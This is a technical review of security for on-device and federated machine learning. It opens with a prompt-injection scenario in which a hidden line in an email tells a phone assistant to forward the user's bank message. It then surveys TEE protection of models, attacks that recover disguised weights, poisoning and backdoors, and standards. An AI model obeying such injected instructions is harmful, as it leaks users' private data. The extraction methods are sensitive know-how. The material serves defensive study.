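An attacker can put instructions in the messages or web pages that an assistant reads, and so mislead it without altering its model or app. Researchers call this prompt injection. It works because a language model has learned to follow instructions but receives the user's request and the content as one sequence of text, with no reliable way to tell which of the two an instruction came from.

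For example, someone might send an email containing a line in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to look up the user's latest bank message and forward it to an outside address. The user sees an ordinary email and asks for a summary, but the assistant also reads the hidden line. An assistant that can only write summaries will at worst produce a misleading one, but if it can also search messages and send emails without asking the user, the attacker may receive the bank message.

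Running the model on the phone avoids sending the email to a cloud service for processing, but it does not prevent this attack. The assistant may have access to the user's messages, contacts and other apps. An attacker who has a copy of the model can also try thousands of wordings in private and send only the one that works best. If the weights are public, the attacker does not need to extract the model from a device first.

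Huang, Zheng and colleagues leave prompt injection to future research because work on the security of mobile models has focused on image classification. They warn that misleading sensor readings or output from a compromised tool could have the same effect as a malicious message. Their review describes no measured attack of this kind on a phone's own language model, so it can't be used to estimate how often one would succeed.

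They recommend that an assistant track where each piece of content came from and treat only the user's own words as instructions. It should have only the permissions it needs for the current task, ask before doing anything sensitive, and be able to undo its actions. In the email example, an assistant allowed to read only that email could not search for the bank message, even if it followed the hidden instruction.

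## How models on devices are protected

A phone has to decrypt a model to run it, so encryption and obfuscation can only make the readable copy harder to find. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is designed to keep that copy where even the phone's owner cannot read it.

### Encrypted files and obfuscated code

Encrypting the model file stops people who only unpack the app and copy its files. But the app needs the key, and an attacker can find a key hidden in the app's code. The developer can instead keep the key in the phone's secure hardware, or send it from a server after the user logs in. Neither option protects the decrypted copy in memory.

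Code obfuscation makes an app harder to understand without changing how it works. A tool might replace function names with random letters, rearrange the instructions and add checks that close the app if someone tries to inspect it while it runs. This slows attackers, and such checks stopped some of Nayan and colleagues' attempts to copy encrypted models. However, an attacker who copies a model once on their own phone can share it with everyone. Tools such as DeMistify can also bypass obfuscation by running the model through the app's own code.

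### Running the whole model in TrustZone

The usual TEE on phones is TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors. It divides the phone into a normal world, which runs Android and its apps, and a secure world, which runs its own small operating system. The hardware blocks the normal world from reading the secure world's memory, even if an attacker controls Android. The phone stores the model encrypted, and only the secure world can decrypt it.

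The main difficulty is that large models don't fit in the secure world's memory, which Moon and colleagues say is typically 10 to 32 megabytes. Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, needs at least 250 times as much, about 8 gigabytes, even after its parameters are rounded to 8-bit numbers. A phone could permanently reserve that much memory for the secure world, but its other apps could not use it. The secure world also normally has no access to the graphics chip or the neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed for neural networks.

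In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured the delay when the secure world takes memory only as needed. Llama-3-8B took 11.6 seconds to get ready. The phone spent 4.2 of those seconds freeing memory for the parameters, because TrustZone can protect only a few contiguous blocks and other apps' data was in the way. Reading the file took another 4.1 seconds and decrypting it 0.9. The main processor then took 165 seconds to process a 512-token prompt.

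The TZ-LLM system shortens the preparation by loading and calculating at the same time. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the phone can load the next layer while it calculates with the current one. If ten layers each took one second to load and one second to calculate, overlapping the work would take 11 seconds instead of 20. When the phone has memory to spare, the system also keeps the first layers in secure memory for the next request.

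To speed up the calculation, TZ-LLM lets both worlds share the NPU. The NPU's normal driver has about 60,000 lines of code, and any flaw in them could endanger the secure world if the whole driver ran there. TZ-LLM therefore puts only about 1,000 lines in the secure world, enough to start a calculation and collect the result. The normal driver still schedules the work, but the secure driver locks Android out of the NPU before giving the NPU access to the model.

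Wang, Shi and colleagues tested the system on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a single-board computer with a Rockchip RK3588 processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. They used 8-bit versions of TinyLlama-1.1B, Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3-3.8B and Llama-3-8B. On three benchmarks covering conversations, summaries and phone-control tasks, the time to first token (the delay before the answer begins) was 76.1% to 90.9% shorter than with a basic TEE system. This was a weak baseline because it started from scratch for every request and used only the main processor.

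TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to begin its answer than an unprotected system that also had to load the model for each request, and it generated later tokens 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. The difference was much larger when the unprotected model was already in memory. For the short prompts in the conversation benchmark, the researchers report an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times.

TZ-LLM does not defend against side channels or physical attacks on memory. Physical attacks are a serious risk when the attacker owns the phone, because TrustZone does not encrypt memory, but they require more skill and equipment than running a free extraction tool. An attacker can also still query the model and train an imitation on its outputs.

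### Splitting the model

Many researchers have instead tried to keep only part of the work in the TEE. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that multiplying inputs by the model's weights accounts for about 66% of a language model's calculations, and operations such as activation functions for less than 8%. In the designs it studies, the graphics processor does the multiplications with disguised weights, and the TEE does the lighter operations and corrects the graphics processor's results.

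For example, suppose a layer has two weight vectors, (3, 1) and (2, 4), and receives the input (1, 2). The correct outputs are 5 and 10. The TEE triples the first vector, halves the second and swaps them, so the graphics processor receives the weight vectors (1, 2) and (9, 3) and returns 5 and 15. The TEE swaps the results back and divides them by 3 and 0.5, which gives 5 and 10. Swapping and dividing the results takes far less work than multiplying a large matrix.

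A complete system also has to hide the inputs, usually by adding random noise that the TEE later removes from the result. The noise must be new each time, because if the TEE adds the same noise *r* to two inputs, an attacker can subtract one disguised input from the other and learn the difference between the originals. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) examines weaknesses in systems that prepare their noise in advance.

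### Recovering disguised weights with ArrowMatch

As the example in the previous section showed, weight vectors that a defender has shuffled and rescaled still point in almost the same directions as those of the public model. For each disguised vector $\tilde w_i$, ArrowMatch, the attack in *Game of Arrows*, picks the closest in direction among the vectors $w_j^{\text{pre}}$ in the same layer of the public model:

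$$\sigma(i)=\arg\max_j \cos\left(\tilde w_i,\;w_j^{\text{pre}}\right).$$

The result, σ(*i*), is the vector's original position. After correcting the vectors' lengths, the attacker trains the reconstructed model briefly to remove the remaining errors. This training requires less than 1% as much data as the developer used, and the attacker gets the labels by querying the protected model.

Wang, Dong and colleagues measured how easily an attacker can tell a private vector's public counterpart from other public vectors. They used cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. The distance averaged 0.0006 between a private vector and its public counterpart, and 0.80 between a private vector and the next-closest public vector.

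The ArrowMatch attack was tested against five schemes (SOTER, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, Tempo and ShadowNet) on BERT-Base, GPT2-Base, GPT2-XL and the image model ViT-Base. It found at least 99.98% of the original positions in the models for which position recovery was reported. The copies were on average 1.67 times as accurate as those an attacker could make with the whole model inside a TEE. The figure was 1.70 with no protection, so the disguises gave almost none.

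*No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) had already described a similar weakness in ShadowNet, with an attack that removed the added noise from the weights and then matched them to a public model by distance. Wang, Dong and colleagues accept that simple disguises may still work for a model trained from scratch, because there is no related public model to match it to, but few developers can afford to train a large language model that way.

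### The proposed repair and how it failed

To hide directions, Wang, Dong and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak. The TEE rescales each weight vector, adds a different multiple of one secret vector *v*, and shuffles the results:

$$\tilde w_i=p_i w_i+q_i v .$$

In the earlier example, let *v* be (1, −3). Adding 2*v* to (3, 1) gives (5, −5), which points in a very different direction. For the input (1, 2), the graphics processor now returns −5 instead of 5. The TEE calculates the input's product with *v*, which is also −5, and subtracts twice that product to recover 5. It can reuse the product for every vector in the layer, so the correction takes little computation.

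The table shows the accuracy of copies made with ArrowMatch. For the earlier disguises, it gives the result for whichever scheme best resisted the attack. The first results column shows attacks with the whole model in a TEE, and the last shows attacks with no protection.

| Model and task | Whole model in TEE | ArrowCloak | Best earlier disguise | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 images | 44.1% | 55.2% | 86.8% | 92.8% |
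| BERT-Base, SST-2 film reviews | 55.3% | 73.5% | 90.4% | 91.9% |
| GPT2-Base, MNLI sentence pairs | 42.6% | 48.9% | 73.3% | 81.2% |
| GPT2-XL, SST-2 film reviews | 67.0% | 60.2% | 94.7% | 95.0% |

On average, copies of models protected by ArrowCloak were 10% more accurate than copies of fully shielded ones. The protection was weaker in some tests, with an 18-point difference for BERT-Base on film reviews. On a desktop computer with Intel's SGX, another type of TEE, GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds per input with ArrowCloak, against 23.3 seconds when run entirely inside the TEE and 4.3 seconds when run with a split that left the weights undisguised.

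*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) broke ArrowCloak with an attack called ArrowRevelio. The attack exploits the fact that ArrowCloak moves every vector in a layer along the same line, whose direction is *v*. Suppose *v* is (0, 0, 1), and ArrowCloak has changed a private vector from (3, 4, 1) to (3, 4, 9). The matching public vector is (3.1, 3.9, 1.2). The cosine between the disguised and public vectors is only 0.68, but if the attacker ignores the third coordinate, the cosine rises to 0.9996.

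The attacker can estimate *v* with a standard matrix calculation (singular value decomposition), because the added multiples of *v* are usually so large that the disguised vectors differ from one another mainly in the direction of *v*. The attacker then removes the component along *v* from both the disguised and public vectors, matches what remains by direction, and works out how much of *v* to subtract from each disguised vector.

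ArrowRevelio needs no queries or training data. Across six combinations of model and task, it matched 99.92% to 100% of the vectors correctly. The reconstructed classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.59 percentage points.

Wang, Dong and colleagues also argued mathematically that breaking ArrowCloak was as hard as solving "learning with errors", a problem on which much modern cryptography relies. To prove this, they needed to show that any method of breaking ArrowCloak could also solve that problem. According to Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, Wang's group had only rewritten ArrowCloak in notation similar to the problem's. The standard problem also requires uniformly random numbers, whereas ArrowCloak's come from the model's weights.

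A defender can use several secret vectors instead of one. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues tested this with BERT-Base on film reviews. With 64 secret vectors, the reconstructed model agreed with the original on 95.53% of inputs. With 512, agreement fell to 48.05%, about what guessing between two answers would give, although the attack still matched 99.98% of the vectors. But for a layer with a 768-by-768 weight matrix, the TEE would need about a third more multiplications to correct for 512 secret vectors than to run the layer itself, so it would save no work by outsourcing the layer.

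### A weakness shared by many disguises

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show that seven published schemes, including ArrowCloak, combine at most four basic operations. If *W* is the private weight matrix, any combination of the four can take the form

$$\tilde W=(W+S+L)\,D\,\Pi .$$

Here *S* changes a small share of the individual weights, *L* adds multiples of a few secret vectors, *D* rescales the columns, and Π shuffles them. The TEE can undo these operations with little computation, but they leave much of each column's direction exposed, because *S* alters too few weights to change the direction much and *L* affects only a few of the column's hundreds of dimensions.

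The Collapse attack compares at least four disguised versions of the same layer. Many systems regularly change their secret keys to limit what an attacker can learn about any one disguise. However, each change gives Collapse another version of the same private weights under a different *L*, which helps it separate the weights from *L*. It then matches the columns to a public model and uses a small amount of labelled data to correct the remaining errors.

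Zhou and colleagues report that Collapse produced accurate copies of models protected by the earlier defences. They also propose a stronger disguise that mixes the columns and alters the rows. On average, it reduced the copies' accuracy to that of copies made without access to the weights. But they tested it only against the existing version of Collapse, not one adapted to the new disguise, and do not claim that it is secure against every attack.

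### AegisGuard and other newer designs

*AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) protects models fine-tuned with small LoRA adapters. Keeping all the adapters in a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects what the developer has added to the public model, but data must constantly move between the TEE and the graphics processor. AegisGuard adds noise during training to identify the adapters that would help a thief most. It keeps those in the TEE, removes parts of them to save memory, and runs the others on the graphics processor.

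An attacker's copy of a model protected by AegisGuard reached about 39% accuracy, the same as with full shielding. AegisGuard responded two to three times faster than earlier split designs and used a quarter of the TEE memory. The paper's abstract reports a general test of model stealing but does not mention an attack that matches directions with a public model. That attack may matter less here because AegisGuard depends mainly on choosing the right adapters to hide. A more relevant test would be whether an attacker can reconstruct the hidden adapters from the exposed ones.

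*LoRO* is a reason for caution about such results. The paper's scheme hides weights with masks built from a few secret vectors and reuses the same components across layers to save memory. The paper reported that the scheme multiplied delay by 1.49, compared with 112 for running everything in the TEE, and that attackers' copies were far less accurate than with previous schemes. Zhou and colleagues later listed the scheme among those vulnerable to Collapse.

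*Amulet* (2025) also disguises weights, to avoid loading a model into the TEE slice by slice. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues propose another such scheme and argue that existing ones are either slow or insecure. Zhou and colleagues did not analyse Amulet, SLIM or AegisGuard, so the results for Collapse do not show whether these three schemes would withstand it.

TZ-LLM weakens the case for splitting a model between the trusted execution environment (TEE) and the rest of the device. If the TEE can use the neural processing unit (NPU), the whole model can stay inside the TEE with a moderate delay, and no disguised weights leave it. Wang, Shi and colleagues add that most methods of disguising weights are incompatible with rounding parameters to fewer bits, which phones need to fit large models into memory.

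### Watermarks for models already shipped

A watermark provides evidence of copying but does not prevent it. Most methods add the watermark during training, which is impractical for a model that developers have already converted to run on phones. THEMIS instead adds its watermark, a set of secret answers to secret trigger inputs, after training.

Suppose an owner has 20 trigger pictures for a model with ten classes. An unrelated model answering at random would give the secret answer to about two of them, and the probability that it would do so for 15 or more is about one in 100 billion. A suspect model that reaches 15 is therefore strong evidence of copying, but the owner cannot tell who copied the model, because every customer received the same watermark.

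The owner must also be able to query the suspect model, which is possible if a competitor sells it in an app but not if a thief uses it privately. A thief could also add another watermark and claim to be the real owner. An app store could settle the dispute if it had recorded the original triggers before releasing the model.

A thief can edit the model as THEMIS does and try to remove the watermark by retraining the model or deleting some of its connections, but part of the watermark may survive. In Lian and colleagues' backdoor experiments, the complete trigger still worked on 35.4% of images after the model was repaired. If a watermark survived equally well, about seven of 20 triggers would still work, which could happen by chance about once in 400 cases. With 100 triggers, about 35 would still work, which would be practically impossible by chance.

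Training an imitation of the model is probably a better way to remove a watermark. If a thief collects the original model's answers only to ordinary pictures, the imitation may never learn the secret answers that form the watermark.

### Why few apps use TEE protection

Moon and colleagues attribute the low adoption of TEEs for models mainly to the design of TrustZone. The secure world has little memory and no accelerator, and it runs specialised operating systems that differ between manufacturers. The software that controls graphics chips and NPUs is often proprietary and written for ordinary operating systems such as Android. Using it in the secure world would mean adapting or rewriting it for each type of secure world, sometimes without the original code.

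Four systems for protecting models on devices each solve only part of the problem. DarkneTZ runs the protected layers without an accelerator and leaves the other layers exposed. ShadowNet disguises the weights it sends to the accelerator, but loses time moving data in and out of the secure world. GPUReplay uses a small driver that can repeat only calculations recorded in advance. StrongBox supports new calculations but modifies the secure monitor, the phone's most privileged software, which manufacturers have good reason not to change.

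ASGARD runs the model in a protected virtual machine, a separate software computer that Android cannot read. The virtual machine can use the manufacturer's existing NPU driver, and its software takes up only about 17 megabytes. On a Rockchip RK3588S, one object-detection model ran 1.36% faster than it did without protection, because the researchers had cut the number of times it handed control back to Android from 13 to 2. Like TZ-LLM, ASGARD does not protect against physical attacks or side channels.

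Both systems also require changes to software that app developers cannot modify on customers' phones, though the changes are small for a phone manufacturer. TZ-LLM adds about 100 lines to the secure operating system and 364 to the Linux kernel, and ASGARD extends the software that isolates virtual machines. Huang, Zhang and colleagues also mention that supporting third-party models in TEEs is difficult. Until manufacturers offer a common way to run such models, a developer who wants TEE protection has to arrange it separately for different phones, whereas encrypting a file works on all of them.

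## Standards written for federated learning

A hospital or phone maker that wants the protections described so far has to specify them for its suppliers and partners, and it can use a published standard instead of writing every rule itself. ETSI, IEEE (an engineering association) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications) have all written documents that deal with federated learning, but the documents differ in how much they can require.

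### How much force each document has

ETSI's report on collaborative AI, TR 104 031, is informative, like all ETSI technical reports, and sets no requirements. Its list of verbs with fixed meanings includes "should" and "may" but not "shall", which ETSI's standards use to express requirements. ETSI does not warrant that the report is technically accurate or sufficient. A supplier can use it as a checklist but cannot be certified against it.

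IEEE standards set mandatory requirements, its recommended practices present the methods it prefers, and its guides describe possible approaches without choosing between them. A supplier that uses a different method from the one in a recommended practice has not broken a mandatory rule.

ITU-T, the ITU's standardisation sector, publishes standards called Recommendations. A Recommendation can contain requirements that a product either meets or fails, but compliance is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

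If each document dealt with updates that are too long, the technical report might explain that a server can clip them, the recommended practice might advise the server to do so, and the Recommendation could require the server to clip any update longer than a stated limit. An assessor could test that requirement by sending an update ten times longer than the limit and checking whether the server clips it. But an assessor could not test a rule that a system "shall resist poisoning" without knowing which attack to use, how many clients are malicious and how much accuracy the model may lose.

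### Threats on each link in ETSI's report

Collaborative AI includes federated learning, transfer learning (using one model as the starting point for another), several programs learning in the same environment, people working with AI, and marketplaces for data and models. ETSI uses the term "agent" for any software that supplies data, trains a model or uses one. In federated learning, the server and the clients all count as training agents.

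ETSI sorts attacks by the link on which they occur and by whether they target the connection, the data, the model or the machine (which ETSI calls the node).

| Link | Connection | Data | Model | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier to trainer | Attacker blocks or congests the link | Supplier sends false data | None listed | Trainer infects a shared camera so that it cannot serve others |
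| Trainer to trainer | Client cuts off other clients | None listed | Client sends a harmful update, or one trainer gives another a bad starting model | Attacker makes the server send old or wrong models |
| Trainer to user of the model | Attacker blocks or congests the link | None listed | Trainer delivers a bad model | None listed |
| User to user of the model | Attacker blocks or congests the link | One agent sends false inputs for a joint prediction | One agent alters the model and passes it on | None listed |

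This list is useful because it includes ordinary attacks on networks and machines, which most research on poisoning leaves out. The flaw in NVIDIA FLARE that lets a malicious message run code on the receiving machine would belong in the last column of the second row.

However, the table covers only attacks that corrupt or interrupt something, not attacks that read what passes along the link. The second row therefore omits attacks in which a server reconstructs a client's data from its update, and the third omits attacks in which a phone owner copies the model. ETSI mentions "reverse engineering" elsewhere, but only in a list of attacks taken from one of its earlier reports.

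### How attacks spread between agents

If agent A's output is agent B's input, and B's output is agent C's input, a false input to A can make all three produce wrong results. In an example from one of ETSI's use cases, a car's speed control may rely on other models that recognise traffic lights, detect pedestrians and measure the speed of surrounding traffic. An attacker who makes the traffic-light model mistake a red light for a green one could make the car drive on without tampering with the speed control.

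ETSI adds that poisoning one agent can affect others that train with it. In federated averaging, one poisoned client can affect many others at once rather than through a chain of clients, because the server sends the same global model to every client it selects for the next round.

The data also passes through several stages, which ETSI calls the data supply chain: acquisition, preparation, training and testing, deployment of the result, and data exchange with others. In collaborative AI, different agents may handle different stages. An attacker can alter the data while one agent stores it or sends it to the next.

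A digital signature lets the recipient check that nobody has changed the data since the sender signed it, but not whether the sender altered it beforehand. In federated learning, the early stages all take place on the client, where no one else can inspect them. A client can therefore train on mislabelled examples and send the resulting update with a valid signature.

### Trust and evidence

ETSI compares two ways of organising trust among agents that may belong to different organisations. In a chain of trust, each agent relies on the one before it, back to a single root. In ETSI's example, B and C trust A, D trusts B, and E trusts C. An attacker who takes over B also endangers D, and one who takes over A endangers all the agents. Under decentralised trust, the agents deal with one another directly, and if an attacker takes over one of them, the others may be able to continue the work.

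A conventional federated system resembles the chain of trust, with the server as its root, since every client accepts the server's model. But the server also has to accept updates that it cannot check against the clients' data, so the server and its clients have to trust each other.

ETSI suggests that decentralised trust could offer better protection, but this depends on who can join. Removing the server does not keep out false clients, so a decentralised group still needs a way to identify real ones, such as the registry of keys that secure aggregation requires.

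Participants may also need non-repudiation, which means evidence that nobody can later deny. For example, each client can sign its updates with a secret key, and the server can store every update with its signature. If someone later finds a backdoor, the operator can show which client sent which update. ETSI mentions that a central authority can certify the keys, or the participants can keep the evidence in a distributed ledger, a shared record that many parties hold and none can secretly change.

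A signature proves who sent an update but not that the update was malicious. Secure aggregation makes the signature even weaker evidence because masks hide what each client contributed. In the earlier example with three clients and masks that cancel, client C sends 4 if its value is 9, and would send 55 if it submitted 60 instead. A signature on either number proves that C sent it, but both numbers look random. To find out what C contributed, the operator would have to remove C's masks, which would expose its private value. ETSI does not discuss this conflict between evidence and privacy.

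### The remedies ETSI surveys

ETSI's main example of a defence against backdoors is CRFL, which certifies individual predictions by clipping the global model and adding noise to it. The certified radius is how far a poisoned model can drift from a clean one before a prediction is no longer certified to withstand it, and a strong attack may exceed that radius. ETSI misleadingly describes the radius as an upper bound on the drift itself.

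ETSI presents blockchains, a type of distributed ledger, as a way to establish trust between organisations. In B-FL, a 2022 proposal, devices send their updates to a nearby primary edge server, which averages them and puts both the updates and the new global model into a block. Other edge servers act as validators and vote on the block, and the devices receive the new model only if the vote succeeds. Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, one voting method that ETSI mentions, needs at least four validators to withstand one that is malicious.

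Validators that repeat the calculation can catch a server that averages dishonestly. In the three-client example from the first section, the correct new parameter was 2.04, so the validators would notice if the primary server recorded 2.10. But if a client exaggerated its example count, every validator would use the same false figure and approve the block.

Putting full updates in a block also lets every validator read them, so any validator could attempt gradient inversion. With a model of 10 million parameters at four bytes each, a round with 6,500 phones would add 260 gigabytes to the ledger. The ledger could store short digests of the updates instead, but validators would then need another way to get the updates to check the average. B-FL therefore seems more practical for a few hospitals than for a keyboard app.

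ETSI also describes BlockFL, a 2020 proposal in which a blockchain network, rather than a central server, combines the updates. It is meant to avoid a single point of failure and give clients a better incentive to take part. An incentive may also attract free-riders, so the network would have to check that clients had done the training.

A separate clause on transfer learning is relevant to on-device models, which developers often build from public ones. A developer may copy the first layers of a public "teacher" model unchanged into a private "student" model. ETSI summarises *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (2018), which describes an attack that exploits these copied layers. The attacker makes small changes to a picture of a cat until the last copied layer produces the same values as it would for a picture of a dog. The later layers receive only those values, so the student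 model classifies the picture as a dog whatever its private weights are.

This attack works without a copy of the private model, so encrypting or shielding that model does not stop it. ETSI lists two possible defences. The app can make small random changes to each picture before classifying it, which disrupts the attacker's precise match, or the developer can adjust the copied layers so they no longer match the teacher model's.

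The clause on data privacy relies on one paper, *A Secure Collaborative Machine Learning Framework Based on Data Locality* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2015). The paper describes a method for data divided among participants by record or by type of information. ETSI reports a mathematical analysis showing that the participants reveal no more than the method requires. The paper predates the term "federated learning" and was published four years before Zhu and colleagues' gradient inversion attack.

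The full text of ETSI's report does not mention gradient inversion, membership inference, secure aggregation or differential privacy. It presents improved privacy as an advantage of federated learning because training data stays with the clients, and refers readers to a 2021 survey for more on security and privacy. ETSI could have included secure aggregation, since Bonawitz and colleagues had published their protocol more than six years before the report appeared.

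ETSI proposes three topics for future standards: communication between AI agents, the shared data supply chain, and trustworthy collaboration with audit and non-repudiation. It does not list privacy as a separate topic.

### IEEE's guide and recommended practice

IEEE's first document on federated learning, IEEE 3652.1-2020, is an architectural guide to building models from data held by different organisations or devices. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *IEEE 3652.1-2020*, the guide defines federated learning and covers its categories, the uses that suit each, performance evaluation, and regulatory requirements. IEEE intended the guide to help organisations meet privacy and security rules, but the abstract does not mention specific attacks.

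IEEE 2986-2023 is a recommended practice that deals mainly with security. According to IEEE (2024), the project began in March 2021, the board approved the text in December 2023, and IEEE published it in April 2024. Its four parts cover malicious and non-malicious failures, requirements for the system and its participants, methods of defence and fault recovery, and the evaluation of privacy and security risks. It also gives guidance for typical uses in different industries.

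Treating malicious and non-malicious failures together makes sense because the server often cannot distinguish an attack from a lost connection, a faulty sensor or an honest client with rare data.

ETSI's report also leaves out recovery. After a poisoning attack, an operator can return to an earlier copy of the model, but only if it kept one and knows roughly when the attack began. Recovering from a backdoor is especially difficult because it may go unnoticed for months.

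Separate requirements for participants are useful in a cross-silo project, where no organisation controls every machine. For instance, the coordinator could have to send everyone the same model, and each hospital could have to check the model it receives. IEEE sells the full text, and its public summary does not list individual attacks or defences, so the summary does not show whether IEEE recommends secure aggregation or how it expects users to measure a risk.

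### The draft ITU Recommendation on security

ITU's *Security requirements and measures of federated machine learning* (2024), numbered X.2212, is a draft devoted entirely to the security of federated learning, with both requirements and advice. It belongs to Study Group 17, the ITU-T group responsible for security, which registered the project in March 2024. The group had considered a similar project two years earlier, in ITU's *Proposal for new work item on X.FML-SR* (2022).

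Three Chinese companies sponsored the work: China Information Communication Technologies Group (CICT), China Unicom and China Telecom. CICT and China Unicom also submitted the final editorial changes in May 2026, together with Kunrun Shengyan (Suzhou) Technology, according to ITU's *X.srm-fml* (2026). The companies behind Gboard, Siri and FLARE are not among the named supporters. Study Group 17 also exchanges information about the project with two IEEE working groups, including the one that wrote IEEE 2986.

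ITU (2026) restricts its draft to people with an ITU member account, but the summary is public. The summary divides federated learning into data preparation, model training and model deployment. According to the summary, sharing parameters and combining models create new opportunities for attackers, but free-riding is the only attack it names. The draft sets requirements and describes measures against the risks it analyses, but the summary does not list these requirements or measures.

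ITU's summary defines federated learning so that original data cannot go to other clients or servers at any stage, and data may be used only where it is stored. Google's newer system does not fit this definition, because phones upload encrypted training data to Google's servers. If the final text keeps this wording, it may be unclear whether X.2212 applies to Google's system, which is one of the largest in use.

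### Whether X.2212 has been approved

Study Group 17 "determined" the draft on 10 June 2026, which is an intermediate step in what the ITU calls the traditional approval process. ITU (2024) sets out the rules:

1. The study group, or one of its working parties, decides that the draft is mature enough to seek approval. The draft then counts as determined.
2. The ITU asks its member states whether the study group may consider the draft for approval. The invitation has to reach them at least three months before the meeting.
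3. The study group may proceed if at least 70% of the replies are in favour, or if no country replies.
4. At the meeting, the member states' delegations must approve the draft without opposition. A delegation may abstain, or it may ask for more time, in which case its country has four weeks to object.
5. The ITU announces the result, normally within four weeks of the meeting.

If ten countries reply and seven are in favour, the study group can consider the draft. But a single delegation can still prevent approval by formally opposing the draft at the meeting.

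The ITU also has an alternative approval process for texts without policy or regulatory implications, which it says do not need a formal consultation of member states. Approved Recommendations have the same status whichever process the study group used.

X.2212 had not completed the approval process by late November 2026. ITU's *Circulars*, a list last updated on 26 November, includes the consultation of member states but no announcement of approval, and ITU still lists the draft among those awaiting a decision. Approval requires a meeting of the study group itself, but the September meetings in Chongqing brought together only working parties and smaller expert groups, as the title of ITU's *Meetings of WP1/17, WP2/17, WP3/17 and WP4/17; and related Rapporteur Groups* (2026) indicates.

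ITU lists Study Group 17's next meetings as 9 December 2026, online, and 18 to 29 January 2027, in Geneva. The online meeting could be enough for approval, since the group approved another security Recommendation at its fully virtual plenary on 6 February 2026, which ITU had announced in *Meeting of Study Group 17; Fully virtual, 6 February 2026* (2025).

Determined drafts usually pass. Study Group 17 approved five texts under the traditional process and did not approve three at its meeting in February and March 2024, and it approved nine and did not approve two in September 2024, according to ITU's *Executive Summary* (2024) of each meeting. A draft that meets opposition goes back to the study group, which can try again.

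### Recommendations already in force

Other ITU-T groups have already completed Recommendations on federated learning, though security is not their main subject. *Requirement and framework of trustworthy federated machine learning based service* (F.748.35), which the ITU approved in June 2024, covers services whose participants do not fully trust one another when they index data, exchange parameters or use the model. It includes a distributed ledger as one option for storing shared records. In one example, a self-driving car takes part in training, a central driving system coordinates the training, and both use a trusted shared store.

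ITU's M.3387, *Management requirements for federated machine learning systems* (March 2024), sets out a functional architecture and requirements for managing a federated system, its models and its data. Its summary describes a federated framework as one in which data owners do not exchange raw data or allow any party to infer another's private information.

Ordinary federated averaging meets only the first of these conditions, because a server can sometimes recover training records from the updates. A conventional system therefore needs further protection if M.3387's second condition is a requirement. If the condition is only a description, it misleads managers about what keeping data on the device achieves.

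The ITU approved F.748.62 on 14 December 2025. It had not yet published the text when it posted the notice of approval, *Technical framework and requirements for device-edge-cloud collaborative federated machine learning* (2025). The standard covers training with a layer of edge servers between the devices and the cloud. If an edge server averages the updates of 50 phones and sends only the average to the cloud, the cloud operator does not see the individual updates. The edge server's operator does see them unless the phones use secure aggregation, and an attacker who takes over the edge server can replace the contribution of all 50 phones at once.

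Other texts cover particular uses of federated learning. In July 2026, Study Group 21, which is responsible for multimedia, determined F.748.83, on visual inspection of electricity grids using federated learning. The group plans to consider it for approval in April 2027. In *Federated Learning & Distributed AI*, an overview of ITU's work, the group also lists a framework for jointly training large foundation models, which would be relevant to the poisoned language models discussed earlier.

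The same overview includes F.748.24, a 2024 framework that uses a distributed ledger to measure how much data and computing power each participant contributes. These measurements could help expose free-riders, but a client that trained on a large poisoned dataset would also score well on a measure based on the quantity of data.

### Comparison

The entries for IEEE and ITU documents in this table come from official abstracts, summaries and notices.

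| Document | Date | Type | Threats named | Measures named | Testable requirements | Public text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI TR 104 031 | 2024 | Technical report | Attacks on links and machines, poisoning, backdoors, spreading attacks | CRFL, blockchains, signatures, formal verification | None, because it is informative | Yes |
| IEEE 3652.1 | 2020 | Guide | None in the abstract | None in the abstract | None in the abstract | Paid |
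| IEEE 2986 | Approved 2023, published 2024 | Recommended practice | Malicious and non-malicious failures | Defence, fault recovery and risk evaluation, without named methods | None in the summary | Paid |
| ITU-T X.2212 | Determined June 2026 | Draft Recommendation | Free-riding; attacks through shared parameters and aggregation | None in the summary | Contains requirements; no tests in the summary | No, members only |
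| ITU-T F.748.35 | June 2024 | Recommendation | Lack of trust between participants | Distributed ledger | Contains requirements; no tests in the summary | Yes |
| ITU-T M.3387 | March 2024 | Recommendation | Privacy and information security in general | Management of systems, models and data | Contains requirements; no tests in the summary | Yes |
| ITU-T F.748.62 | December 2025 | Recommendation | None in the notice | None in the notice | None in the notice | Not yet published in December 2025 |

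H.FML-AC, which Study Group 21 lists under a provisional name, is the project that comes closest to a set of tests. ITU describes it as criteria for assessing federated learning platforms on points such as account management, control of the participating machines, and encryption and decryption performance. An assessor can measure all of these, but a platform could do well on every one and still average a backdoored update into the global model if the update came from an attacker with a valid account, an authorised machine and a properly encrypted connection.

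## General AI security standards and EU law

Standards written for AI in general also apply to federated and on-device systems. Some of them set firm requirements, whereas ETSI's report on collaborative AI sets none and ITU-T X.2212 will set them only if the ITU approves it. But most of the requirements in the general standards suit a company that collects its own training data and runs the model on its own servers. They are harder to apply when the data and the model are on users' phones.

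### ETSI's baseline requirements

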